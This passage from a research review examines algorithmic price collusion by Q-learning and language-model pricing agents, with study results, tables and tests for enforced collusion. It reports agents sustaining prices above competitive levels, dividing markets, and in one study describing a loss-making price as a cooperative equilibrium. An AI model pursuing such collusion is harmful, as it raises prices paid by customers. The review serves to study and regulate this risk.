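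After 500,000 rounds, 667 of 1,000 runs had reached a Nash equilibrium with profits above this benchmark, and 241 of those were at the joint maximum. With 25 possible prices instead of seven, the sellers almost never reached a Nash equilibrium. They usually fell into a cycle of small price cuts and sudden jumps, a pattern also seen at petrol stations. Average profits stayed above the benchmark, but the gains were very uneven because the same seller always made the costly jump, while its rival kept undercutting and earned about half the monopoly profit or more. The seller that raised its price could have improved its strategy but had not learned how, so customers in such a market face a stable pattern of high prices that isn't a Nash equilibrium.

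In *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence*, Ballestero added uncertainty to Klein's model. Profits stayed above competitive levels, but as the market became less predictable, price wars replaced constant high prices and regular price cycles.

### How separate learners end up at high prices

Each Q-learner treats its rival as part of the market, but the rival's pricing keeps changing. At first both sellers choose randomly from the 15 prices, and the best price against such a rival is about 1.58, well above the competitive price. If each seller then repeatedly made its best reply to the other, prices would step down to 1.473, as in the earlier undercutting example. A Q-learner may stop cutting its price well before that because of how it values a price cut.

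If both sellers keep charging 1.775, each earns 0.322 per round, which is worth 6.44 in total at a discount factor of 0.95. A seller that cuts its price to 1.60 earns 0.353 that round, a gain of only 0.031. The rest of the cut's entry in the seller's table is a discounted estimate of what the next situation is worth. If that estimate is about 0.5% below 6.44, the cut looks like a loss. The low estimate may be correct, because the rival lowers its price after a cut, or it may be wrong because the seller happened to try the cut during a few bad rounds.

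The learner gets few chances to find out which. With the settings used for the table above, it visits each of its 3,375 entries about 20 times through random choices alone. Half of those visits fall in the first 58,000 rounds, when the rival still chooses at random at least 79% of the time. Much of what the learner has learned about unusual situations is therefore based on how the rival used to behave. As random experiments die out, the learner charges only the prices it already rates highest. It tries price cuts that it overrates and so corrects those entries, but it doesn't try cuts that it underrates, so those errors remain.

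The same neglect could also trap sellers at low prices, but the starting values make high prices more likely. Two sellers charging the competitive price each earn 0.223 per round, worth 4.46 in total. The best entry in a new table starts at about 6.28, so a seller at the competitive price has many untested alternatives with higher entries and keeps changing its price. At a price of 1.775, it earns more than any starting entry and has no reason to try other prices. This explanation is simplified, since the entries change throughout the experiments, but Calvano and colleagues' tests with other starting tables are consistent with it. The profit index was among the lowest, though still above 0.70, when the entries were based on a rival that always charged the competitive price. It was nearly 1 when every entry started at a large constant value and the sellers made no random experiments.

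### Correcting the prices nobody charged

Asker, Fershtman and Pakes tested a remedy for such neglected entries in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing* (2024). After each round, their modified learner also updates the entries for prices it didn't charge, using the profit each would have earned against its rival's price in that round. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that this lowered prices to the competitive level among sellers that optimized only for current profit.

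In the example, a seller charging 1.775 would calculate that 1.60 would have earned 0.353 instead of 0.322, and it would switch. Its rival would do the same, and both would keep cutting their prices to about 1.473. Under the ordinary rule, prices had stayed high because the sellers failed to evaluate the alternatives. A threat of punishment could not have kept them high, since these sellers ignore the future. The new rule requires more information, because a seller must know enough about demand to estimate its sales at prices it did not charge.

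In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reply that the ordinary learners in that study explored mechanically, not at random. Such a learner starts with inflated estimates and tries another price when the current one earns less than expected. They maintain that learners that update only their estimate for the price they charged do develop genuinely collusive strategies when they experiment at random.

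The earlier control test gives this reply some support, because short-sighted sellers that experimented at random reached an index of only 0.16. But it doesn't rule out similar mistakes among patient sellers, who could more easily miss the benefit of cutting the price from 1.775 to 1.60. The cut looks almost 10% better to a seller that cares only about this round, but the same gain is only 0.5% of the total at stake for a patient seller, so a much smaller error can hide it.

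Two learners can also make the same mistake together. Banchio and Mantegazza, in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, describe how errors in the sellers' estimates can become correlated and keep prices high without any punishment, an effect they call spontaneous coupling. A market with only two prices shows why this matters:

| | Rival charges 1.473 | Rival charges 1.925 |
|---|---|---|
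| Seller charges 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.368 |
| Seller charges 1.925 | 0.118 | 0.337 |

The lower price earns more in both columns. But if the sellers always change price together, each observes only two of the four cells, 0.223 when it charges 1.473 and 0.337 when it charges 1.925. It learns to estimate that the higher price is better because it attributes the extra profit to its own price, when that profit came from its rival's higher price.

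Hansen, Misra and Pai (2020) found a related effect with a different learning algorithm, which tries whichever price still has the highest plausible profit. According to Klein, who reviews their work, when demand was fairly predictable, sellers using this algorithm began to test the same prices at the same time and never learned that undercutting each other was profitable. Klein cautions that similar coordination in an older quantity-setting model broke down after small changes to the payoffs, and that the 2020 result may be just as fragile.

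### Deep learning and trading

Replacing the table with a neural network doesn't obviously remove the problem. *By Fair Means or Foul* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2024) tested three or five sellers using either deep Q-networks, which estimate the value of each action, or proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts the strategy directly. Each run lasted 10,000 episodes of 365 rounds. The sellers' cost was 1, and the researchers took 1.01 as the competitive price and 1.50 as the monopoly price. Average prices ended up above the monopoly price. They varied more when buyers were more sensitive to price, and more still with five sellers, which reduced earnings considerably. Hiding rivals' prices from the sellers made no significant difference.

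The design makes these prices hard to interpret, though. In the strictest version, every buyer chose the cheapest seller, so 1.01 is a sensible benchmark. In the loosest version, each seller's share of buyers was proportional to the gap between its price and a maximum of 2. Solving the published formulas for a single-round Nash equilibrium gives a price of 1.60 with three sellers and 1.56 with five. Sellers in that version could therefore charge the equilibrium price, without colluding, and still appear to charge more than the monopoly price.

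The rule for changing prices also pushes them up. Each seller chooses one of seven adjustments, and a formula that prevents negative prices converts that choice into the seller's next price. A seller at 1.01 that chooses "no change" moves to 1.32. Schlechtinger and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can raise prices, and they start every episode from random prices to offset this, but the upward push continues within the episode. The study is therefore weaker evidence of learned restraint than its main result suggests.

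In financial trading, colluding means placing smaller orders. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) uses a standard model in which two informed traders know what an asset is worth, while other people trade at random. A dealer sees only the combined orders and raises the price as they grow, so larger orders reduce the informed traders' profit on each unit. In competition, each informed trader orders 0.71 units for every unit of the asset's value. If both ordered only 0.53, each would earn an eighth more.

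Forward-looking Q-learners went 86% of the way from the competitive order size to the collusive one. Learners that considered only the current trade went even further, 124% of that distance, so the threat of future punishment can't explain the restraint. Tran and Yu attribute it to a bias that Dou, Goldstein and Ji identified in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). Random orders move the price, which makes a trader's profit vary by chance, and the variation grows with the size of the trader's own order. In the competitive equilibrium, a trader whose asset is worth 1 expects to earn about 0.24, with a standard deviation of 0.33 from random orders alone. Bad luck can make a large order look worse than it is, and the learner then abandons the order and never corrects its estimate. Good luck has a less lasting effect, because the learner repeats the order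 and corrects its estimate. The bias disappeared when Tran and Yu also updated the learners' estimates for orders they had not placed, as Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had done with prices.

The effect of noise therefore varies. Random demand made Calvano and colleagues' sellers collude less, but random orders helped the traders reach a collusive-looking outcome by accident. When Tran and Yu reduced the noise in their market to a tenth of its original level, the profit index fell from 0.46 to 0.28.

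### Would real firms wait that long?

At the midpoint of Calvano and colleagues' settings, the sellers needed 850,000 rounds on average, fewer than the 1.5 million mentioned earlier but still about 24 years at one price change every 15 minutes. For part of that time, a firm would charge real customers random prices. Grondin and colleagues compare this to a prisoner who learns to cooperate only after many lifetimes in prison. *Artificial Collusion*, a paper in *Management Science*, objects that Q-learners can find collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to what the firm is trying to maximise. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, the first 100 rounds carry 99.4% of the weight in the seller's objective, so profits after 850,000 rounds count for almost nothing.

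A more realistic discount factor doesn't easily solve this. At an annual interest rate of 5%, a firm that reprices every 15 minutes would have a discount factor of about 0.9999986. But Q-learning works poorly when the factor is so close to 1. Klein's sellers failed to learn properly in that range, and Calvano and colleagues saw the profit index decline.

Calvano and colleagues offer two replies. Profits start to rise long before the strategies stop changing, so customers could be paying more while the software is still learning. Firms can also train their software in a simulated market before releasing it, and a whole training session takes only a few seconds of computing time.

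Offline training is less suited to collusion than to chess, because collusion depends on the partner, while a good chess move is good against almost anyone. Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing trained sellers with partners from other sessions and turning off random experiments. The profit index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. That recovery would still take tens of thousands of rounds at real prices, or months if sellers set a price every 15 minutes. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also stopped the sellers from learning after the switch, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13 and could not recover.

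Offline training therefore shortens the wait but does not eliminate it, at least for firms that train separately. The pretrained programs in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, which kept learning after release, had an intermediate profit index of about 0.5. Firms that bought the same trained program from one supplier could avoid much of the coordination problem, but Grondin and colleagues cite a brief in which the US Federal Trade Commission argues that existing law already covers this practice.

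The learning time also depends on the learner and the market. Schlechtinger and colleagues report that Hettich (2021) shortened it, partly by replacing the table with a neural network. Calvano and colleagues note that millions of interactions can take place within days or even hours in financial markets, so the learning time may not be much of an obstacle there.

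## Price collusion among language-model agents

Language models don't need the long training that makes Q-learners impractical for most shops. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether such models also reach high prices. They used GPT-4 in their main experiment and repeated it with GPT-5.2 in the latest revision, from August 2026.

### What a seller reads and writes each round

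Two agents, each acting for one seller, compete for 300 rounds in the two-seller market of the earlier sections. Every round, each agent receives its instructions, its cost per unit and a price that supposedly no customer would exceed. It also receives a record of its own prices, sales and profits, and its rival's prices, over the last 100 rounds. It doesn't receive the demand formula, and nothing in the prompt reveals that the rival is a program. The agents can't send each other messages.

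A model keeps no memory from one request to the next, so the researchers gave each agent two text files, one for plans and one for insights. The agent rewrites both before it sets a price, and the new versions appear in its next prompt. In trials with a single seller, the agent reached the best price in all 12 runs with these files, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers blanked both files after every round. The researchers used similar trials to choose the model. GPT-4 found the best price in all three runs, while the four other candidates never did. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs, both times within the first six rounds.

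### A sentence that changes the price

Fish and colleagues wrote two prompts. Both make long-run profit the top priority, and neither mentions cooperation, retaliation or price wars. The first also instructs the agent not to take actions that "undermine profitability". The second encourages risky or aggressive experiments and points out that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

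They ran each prompt 21 times and averaged the results over the last 50 rounds. With the second prompt, the mean price was 1.689 and each seller earned about 0.286 per round, for a price index of 0.48 and a profit index of 0.55. The first prompt led to substantially higher prices, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the monopoly level.

The extra sentence in the second prompt seems to lower prices by changing what the agents focus on, rather than by telling them something they didn't know. Agents with the first prompt wrote more about holding a profitable price range, while those with the second wrote more about undercutting. When Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether a lower price than the competitor's would typically sell more, the agents answered yes in all 20 trials with either prompt.

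To test whether these written plans affect prices, the researchers rewound finished runs to an early round, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights and let it set its price again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average. Inserting sentences about undercutting in the same way lowered it by 0.038. Erasing the insights could have affected prices too, but it could hardly explain why they moved in opposite directions. The effects are real but small, each less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, although the test measured only one round's response to one changed file.

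The GPT-5.2 repeat, from February 2026, used the first prompt and high reasoning effort. The mean price was 1.79 (a price index of 0.70), but the mean profit was only 0.272 (a profit index of 0.43). Two sellers who both charged 1.79 would each have earned 0.325, so some runs must have ended with prices far above the average or with one seller charging much less than the other. GPT-5.2 still priced above the competitive level, but it collected less of the monopoly gain than GPT-4 had with the same prompt.

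Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the original experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The first prompt again led to higher prices than the second, but prices under both prompts were lower than in the original experiment. With the first prompt, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price and about 5% above the monopoly price. With the second, the mean price was below the competitive price. The original finding that both prompts lead to prices above the competitive level therefore did not hold for this model.

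Wording also mattered in auctions. Fish and colleagues had two agents bid repeatedly for an item that was worth the same to both, where the winner pays its own bid. In a single auction, competition pushes both bids up to the item's full value and leaves no profit. In the repeated auctions, agents earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value per auction when told in their prompt that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6% when told that higher bids win more often.

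### Four sellers, four models

These experiments used one model for both sellers, but competing firms may well buy pricing tools built on different models. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran markets of four sellers with a small model from each of four companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. He set their reasoning to the lowest available level. He used a shortened version of Fish and colleagues' first prompt, with a record covering 20 rounds and a limit of 40 words each for the plan and the insight.

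With four sellers, the same demand formula gives a competitive price of 1.33, with a profit of 0.082 per seller, and a monopoly price of 2.05, with a profit of 0.201 per seller. Lee tested eleven market compositions, with 20 runs of 200 rounds each, and measured the last 50 rounds. In the table, a run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50 rounds.

| Sellers | Mean price | Profit index | Average index of the same-model markets | Settled runs (of 20) |
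|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | | 19 |
| 4 Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | | 14 |
| 4 GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 2 Claude, 2 GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3 |
| 2 GPT, 2 DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 0.04 | 2 |
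| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 |

Claude sellers captured 79% of the monopoly rent, the extra profit from charging the monopoly price instead of the competitive one. They usually agreed on a single price within 10 to 15 rounds and kept it. Gemini sellers captured 72% on average, but in four of their 20 runs the price stayed at 3.00, which every Gemini seller charged in the first round. At that price, 93% of customers buy nothing and each seller earns about 0.034, less than half the competitive profit. The agents nonetheless described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. In half of the DeepSeek runs, sellers undercut each other until the price was near the competitive level. In the rest, the price stopped between 1.6 and 2.2.

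GPT sellers captured none of the rent, but in 14 of 20 runs their prices drifted up to between 2.8 and 3.2, more than a cartel would charge. In two runs, prices fell below cost. According to Lee, the GPT agents' plans contain no profit calculation, only a rule to stay close to the other sellers, so prices follow whichever seller changed its price last. A regulator who looked only at the profit index would mistake this for competition.

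Mixing models didn't reliably reduce collusion. The average index was 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 across all same-model markets, a difference that chance could easily produce. Markets with Gemini did better than the average of their same-model counterparts, markets with Claude but no Gemini did worse, and the market with one seller of each kind did much worse. These individual effects are tentative, because none remains statistically significant once Lee corrects for testing seven mixtures. The gaps between the Claude and Gemini markets and the DeepSeek and GPT markets do remain significant after such a correction. In the last column, no market with GPT sellers settled in more than 5 runs, while every market without them settled in at least 14.

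### The seller that raises the price earns less

In a mixed market, the price that sellers end up near depends on where they start and when they stop changing their prices. Gemini always opens at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50, both above the monopoly price, so prices fall at first. In rounds 2 to 30, each cuts its price after about half of all new undercuts by a rival. After round 30, Gemini does so only 22% of the time and Claude 18%, so a rival that has settled a few cents lower can stay there.

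A difference of a few cents in price has a large effect on profit. If two sellers charge 2.05 and the other two charge 2.00, the cheaper pair earn 0.216 each and the more expensive pair 0.185. All four owe their profits to the high general price level, but the sellers that do most to keep it high earn less. In Lee's mixed markets, every pairing fits the same profit ranking, with DeepSeek first, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Among the three models that settle, Gemini raises prices the most and earns the least.

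In human markets, economists call this pattern price leadership. It also appeared when Fish and colleagues matched an agent using their first prompt with one using their second. Both agents charged more than the competitive price, but the first charged more than the second and earned less. A firm choosing a pricing tool would therefore prefer one that leaves it to others to keep prices up. If every firm chose on that basis, there might be no price leader left, though neither experiment lets firms change their tools.

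### Identical goods and the deployment interface

In all the markets so far, the sellers' products differ slightly, so undercutting wins only some of the rival's customers. Bichler and colleagues mainly studied identical goods, where every customer buys from the cheapest seller and the competitive price is almost equal to cost. High prices should be much harder to sustain there. In the differentiated market, the best undercut from the monopoly price raises a seller's profit by 22%. With identical goods, two sellers at the same price share the customers equally, and one that lowers its price by a cent gets nearly all of them and almost doubles its profit. The grim trigger then works only if the discount factor is at least about 0.5, compared with 0.39 in the differentiated market.

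Most ordinary learning algorithms do compete in this setting. Bichler and colleagues tested every pairing of seven such algorithms, including each against itself, for ten million rounds. Of the 21 pairings without an algorithm called UCB, 20 ended in the competitive region. UCB, which keeps trying whichever price still has the highest plausible profit, stayed close to the price ceiling when it played against itself, with a price index of 0.93 on a scale from 0 (cost) to 1 (the ceiling). Pairs that could work out what every other price would have earned became competitive within 10,000 rounds, while pairs that learned only from their own profits typically needed about 600,000.

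A language-model agent adapts faster than a pricing algorithm with a long learning phase, and profits by undercutting it during that phase. This gives firms a reason to buy language-model agents, but most of the advantage disappears against learning algorithms that can evaluate every price at once.

When language models compete on price, the outcome depends on the deployment interface. In one version, which follows Fish and colleagues, each model reads the raw record of past prices, including its rival's, and sets a single price each round. Two such agents sustain high prices even when their goods are identical.

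In another version, the model makes a decision only once every 25 rounds, which costs far less. It reads a summary of past results instead of the raw record and outputs a list of probabilities, such as a 50% chance of charging $10 and a 50% chance of charging $9. The software then draws a price from that list in each of the next 25 rounds. Two agents set up this way move toward the competitive price, whether they decide every 25 rounds or every 50.

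An example suggests why. Suppose two sellers with no costs both use the list above, and one customer arrives each round. A price of $10 earns nothing when the rival draws $9 and $5 when the rival also draws $10, for an average of $2.50. A price of $9 earns $9 when the rival draws $10 and $4.50 when the rival also draws $9, for an average of $6.75. The summary makes $9 look far better, so the model shifts probability toward lower prices. Once both sellers charge $9, the same comparison favours $8. If both had charged $10 every round, each would have earned an average of $5 per round, and the raw record would have shown that the rival also kept its price up.

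Bichler and colleagues built a small algorithm that imitates this search. It keeps most of its previous probabilities, adds weight to prices that recently earned well, and rarely tries higher ones. That was enough to reproduce both the fall toward competitive prices and the profitable undercutting of slower learners. But the two interfaces differ in the form of the answer, the record, the time between decisions and the wording of the prompt. The comparison therefore shows that deployment can decide the outcome, but not how much each difference contributes.

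The most unusual pattern arose when the two agents had different interfaces. One agent saw the raw record and named a single price. The other gave probabilities every round, worked from a summary and couldn't see its rival's prices. The first agent held a high price, and the second gradually learned how far it had to undercut that price to win the customers. With identical goods, an undercut seller sells nothing, so the first agent would briefly drop its price to take some sales and then return to the ceiling. Bichler and colleagues call this "anchor-and-harvest". Prices can stay above cost for both sellers, but they keep moving and never settle at an equilibrium of the single-round game, so a test for steady, matching prices would miss the pattern.

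### Which differences break the pattern

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, argue that high prices depend on agents being similar in ways they rarely are in real markets. They used a 32-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, small enough to run on their own machines, in the differentiated two-seller market. The prompt stated a discount factor, and they ran each setting ten times for up to 1,000 rounds. A run stopped early if the prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds.

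| Sellers | Mean price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents (δ = 0.95) | 1.801 | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents (δ = 0) | 1.472 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.619 | 10% |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | 1.576 | 7% |
| One agent, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 1.506 | 2% |
| One agent, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.583 | 8% |
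| One 32-billion and one 14-billion model | 1.775 | 21% |

The runs with Q-learners never settled, so those two rows give the lower of the two prices in the last round.

Keppo and colleagues derive a condition that explains why hidden prices should matter. If a rival notices an undercut only with probability ρ, the grim trigger works when

δ ≥ undercut gain / (undercut gain + ρ × punishment loss),

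where the undercut gain is the undercut profit minus the collusive profit, and the punishment loss is the collusive profit minus the competitive one. In the two-seller market at the monopoly price, these are 0.074 and 0.115. The threshold is 0.39 if the rival always notices, 0.56 if it notices half the time and 0.87 if it notices one time in ten. Their agents had a discount factor of 0.95, so a 4% chance of detection would have been enough in theory. The agent that couldn't see its rival's prices could still see its own sales drop, which would have given an undercut away. But it settled on 1.60 and stayed there, while its better-informed rival charged 1.55. The problem seems to have been a failure to respond, which the theory takes for granted.

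Keppo and colleagues conclude from the Q-learner result that Q-learners and language models can't interpret each other's signals. But they trained each Q-learner with another Q-learner, then paired it with a language model for only a thousand rounds. Calvano and colleagues found that an unfamiliar partner disrupts collusion even between two Q-learners, which need tens of thousands of rounds to restore most of it. A thousand rounds may therefore be too few for a Q-learner to collude with a language model, whatever signals the model sends.

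Pairing a larger model with a smaller one hardly changed prices, although the agents took more than twice as long to settle. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the larger model's final price was about 1.75 and the smaller model's was about 1.80. They call the larger model the leader because it held prices steady early on, but by the end it was undercutting the smaller one, and at those prices it would earn about 15% more.

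Adding sellers also appeared to break the pattern, but the comparison used the wrong baseline. Keppo and colleagues report prices 36% above the competitive level with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five, all measured against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The competitive price falls as sellers are added, so solving the demand formula for each number of sellers gives larger markups.

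| Sellers | Mean price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Above the competitive price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.801 | 1.473 | 1.925 | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.000 | 1.370 | 2.000 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.632 | 1.331 | 2.054 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.514 | 1.312 | 2.097 | 15% | 0.26 |

Collusion weakened with four and five sellers, as it did among Q-learners and people, but it didn't disappear. Three sellers reached exactly the monopoly price. Five sellers never settled on a price, but even the lowest price in the final round averaged 15% above the competitive price.

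### Why the studies disagree

Keppo and colleagues repeated part of their work with GPT-5-mini, using five runs per setting, and "fragile" describes those results less well. Two patient agents charged 2.31. Pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one lowered the price to 2.00, and hiding the rival's prices from one agent lowered it to 2.09. All three prices are above the monopoly price of 1.925. Two sellers who both charge 2.31 earn 0.239 each, a profit index of 0.14, whereas at 2.00 the index is 0.96. The differences between agents therefore lowered prices but probably raised the sellers' profits, because the identical agents had priced too far above the monopoly level.

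The choice of measure therefore accounts for part of the disagreement. Keppo and colleagues measure how far prices exceed the competitive level, so GPT-5-mini looks like the strongest colluder. Lee measures profit, so GPT-5 nano, which also raises prices past the most profitable level, appears not to collude. The models differ in other ways too, but customers face very high prices in both cases. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 kept more of the extra profit from higher prices. Both are larger than Lee's model, and GPT-5.2 had far more room to reason, so Lee's result for the cheapest GPT model is weak evidence about the rest of the family.

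The studies also tested patience with instructions of very different strength, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. Fish and colleagues wrote a third prompt, stating that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later". It had no visible effect on the mean price, which was 1.685 instead of 1.689, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. Keppo and colleagues removed the price rise completely by giving both agents a discount factor of zero, which makes future profit worthless. The third prompt only states a preference that any firm able to put money in a bank would have, and it keeps the goal of maximising profit over many periods.

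Whether variety among agents protects customers depends on what varies. Keppo and colleagues changed an agent's goal or its information, and a seller told to ignore the future has a strong reason to undercut its rivals. Lee changed only the model, keeping the goal and information the same, and the average effect was close to zero. If two firms buy from different AI companies but give their agents the same long-run goal and market data, their situation is closer to Lee's markets.

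Stopping rules may also affect the results. Keppo and colleagues ended most two-seller runs after about 140 to 200 rounds, once prices had stayed close together. Lee did not stop runs early because his pilot runs sometimes changed course late, more often with some models than others.

However, the studies by Fish and colleagues, Lee, Garra, and Keppo and colleagues all have the model read a raw record and then name a single price every round. Bichler and colleagues also found high prices with this interface. The agreement among these studies is therefore weaker evidence about cheaper deployments that consult the model less often and show it only summaries.

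### Dividing up products

Sellers can also avoid competing by staying out of each other's markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) had two firms each choose how much of two products to make. The price of each product is 100 minus half the total quantity the two firms make of it. Firm A can make the first product for 40 per unit and the second for 50, and firm B has the reverse costs. The agents running the firms play 50 rounds without knowing how many there will be. They can see the last 15 rounds and keep files of plans and insights. Both firms use the same model, and the current version of the study tests six: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

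If both firms compete in both products, then in the single-round Nash equilibrium the cheaper producer of each product makes 46.7 units and the other makes 26.7. The price is 63.3, and each firm earns 1,444 in total. If each firm instead makes only its cheaper product and acts as a monopolist, it sells 60 units at a price of 70 and earns 1,800. Customers' gain from trade falls to 67% of its competitive level.

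Lin and colleagues measure concentration with a standard index, the sum of the squared market shares, which is 0.5 when two firms share a market equally and 1 when one has it all. Ordinary competition gives 0.54 in their setup. In an example run with GPT-4.1, the index reached 1 in both products and customers' gain fell to about 73% of its competitive level. The firms also divided the products between them in a run where the costs were 49 and 50, so they didn't need a large cost difference to settle which firm would take which product.

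Measuring market concentration without also measuring output would exaggerate the harm to customers. A firm that leaves a product to a cheaper producer saves resources, and customers lose only if the remaining firm then holds back output. Lin and colleagues report that many of the models divided the markets, but only a few also restricted production enough to hurt customers.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) based the experiments in *Institutional AI* on this game and added pairs of models from different companies. According to Lee's summary, those pairs colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, which fits Lee's own finding that mixing models does little by itself to prevent collusion.

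A firm that has left a market could profit by coming back. If A makes 60 units of the first product, B can add 20, which lowers the price to 60 and earns B an extra 200 that round, an increase of 11%. Lin and colleagues observed that agents never returned to a market they had left, and they interpret this as a sign that the agents understood the other firm would retaliate. Agents that never considered returning would have behaved the same way. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher would have to send one firm back into the market and see how the other responds.

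## How to tell enforced collusion from prices that are merely high

Suppose both sellers in the two-seller market have charged 1.81 for a hundred rounds, which gives a price index of 0.75. Each seller may be keeping its price up because the other would retaliate against a cut. Both may have misread the market and never discovered that a lower price would earn more. Or each may add 81% to its cost, whatever the other does. The prices, profits and index are identical in all three cases. The cases differ only in how the sellers would respond to a price cut, and neither seller has made one. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* warns against confusing high algorithmic prices with algorithmic collusion.

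A longer price history doesn't necessarily show whether sellers are enforcing collusion. Fish and colleagues measured how closely each GPT-4 seller's price followed its rival's previous price, because a seller that retaliates lowers its price after its rival does. But a seller pursuing only its current profit also lowers its price when its rival becomes cheaper. Tran and Yu repeated the measurement with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and told it that only the current round counted. That gave it no reason to punish a rival, yet its price followed the rival's previous price twice as strongly as GPT-4's did.

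### Forcing a price cut

Calvano and colleagues dealt with this problem by forcing a price cut. After their Q-learners had finished training, they made one seller switch for a single round to whatever price earned it the most in that round, then let both sellers follow their tables again. The rival cut its price in response, and within a few rounds both prices climbed back to their old level. Economists call this an impulse-response test. Calvano and colleagues took the result as evidence of a scheme of reward and punishment, which economists' strict definition of collusion requires.

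Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced this pattern when they ran the test on their 1,024 trained pairs with learning switched off. The average price before the cut was 1.775. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, by 0.303 on average, and 1,006 pairs then returned to their old prices or price cycle. The seller forced to cut its price gained 0.035 in that round but lost 0.208 in later rounds, after discounting. The cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs.

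The cause of this pattern is more controversial. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On Algorithmic Collusion and Reward–Punishment Schemes*, found that Q-learners start the same kind of price war when a rival raises its price. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed this. When they made one seller charge the monopoly price for a round, the other cut its price to about 1.51 in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, even though the increase had brought it extra customers.

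This doesn't rule out punishment. A plan such as "if anyone charges anything but 1.775, compete for three rounds" would deter undercutting. Epivent and Lambin accept that an equilibrium can include such a rule, but they point out that no documented human cartel has behaved this way. Another of their tests is harder to reconcile with a cartel. When they shifted the list of allowed prices to below the competitive level, the learners punished rivals for moving up toward that level, even though both sellers would have earned more at the higher price.

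*Artificial Collusion*, by Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, raises a more general objection. It shows that strategies that are neither equilibria nor punishment schemes can produce the whole pattern, including an unprofitable price cut. A systematic test would have to compare a seller's plan with every alternative. If there are two possible prices and sellers remember one round, a seller faces four situations and has 16 possible plans, so a researcher can check them all. With 15 prices, the number of plans has 265 digits.

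*Algorithmic Collusion* (Calvano and colleagues, 2023) gave two reasons for calling the collusion among its randomly experimenting learners genuine rather than spurious: rivals responded to forced price cuts, and prices fell when the sellers cared less about the future. The findings about price rises weaken the first reason. The second is also open to doubt because, as an earlier example showed, a patient seller can more easily overlook the small benefit of a price cut.

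### Pairing trained sellers with strangers

A seller that has learned to punish cheats might be expected to punish a new rival for cheating too. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) tested this by training Q-learners in a version of the market with 20 prices, then stopping the learning and pairing sellers from different training runs. Collusion vanished and did not recover with further play. Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that each seller had adapted to the quirks of the one partner it trained with.

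When each seller could see only its own last price, prices stayed high even after sellers were matched with new rivals. But a seller that can't see its rival's price can't respond when the rival cuts it, so nobody was enforcing the high prices that carried over best to new pairings.

The drop in the price index from 0.669 to 0.134, mentioned earlier, comes from the same test in the 15-price market, where Lopes de Moraes and De Losso made 2,000 random new pairings of their frozen sellers. The sellers had learned to return to their settled price only from the situations their old partner tended to create. Disagreement about which price to charge doesn't explain the drop, because the index fell almost as far, to 0.138, when the new partners came from pairs that had settled on the same price.

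The frozen sellers also did badly against a rival that does punish. When they faced a scripted grim-trigger opponent that began at a cooperative price, 77% of them undercut it within four rounds and triggered its permanent punishment. They would have earned more in the long run by not undercutting.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that collusion here is a convention of the pair, not a strategy that either seller would bring to a new partner. Rematching supports that conclusion, but it can't show that the original pairs lacked enforcement. Two human cartels with different secret signals might both collapse if they swapped members, even if each had previously punished members who cheated.

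### Why prices come back, and whether cheating pays

A return to the old price after a forced cut may be a mechanical effect rather than forgiveness at the end of a punishment. A frozen seller's next price depends only on the last two prices, so each of the 225 possible situations leads to exactly one next situation. Prices must therefore end up in a repeating loop, which may consist of a single situation. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found only one loop, so prices had to return to it after a cut, a rise or any other disturbance.

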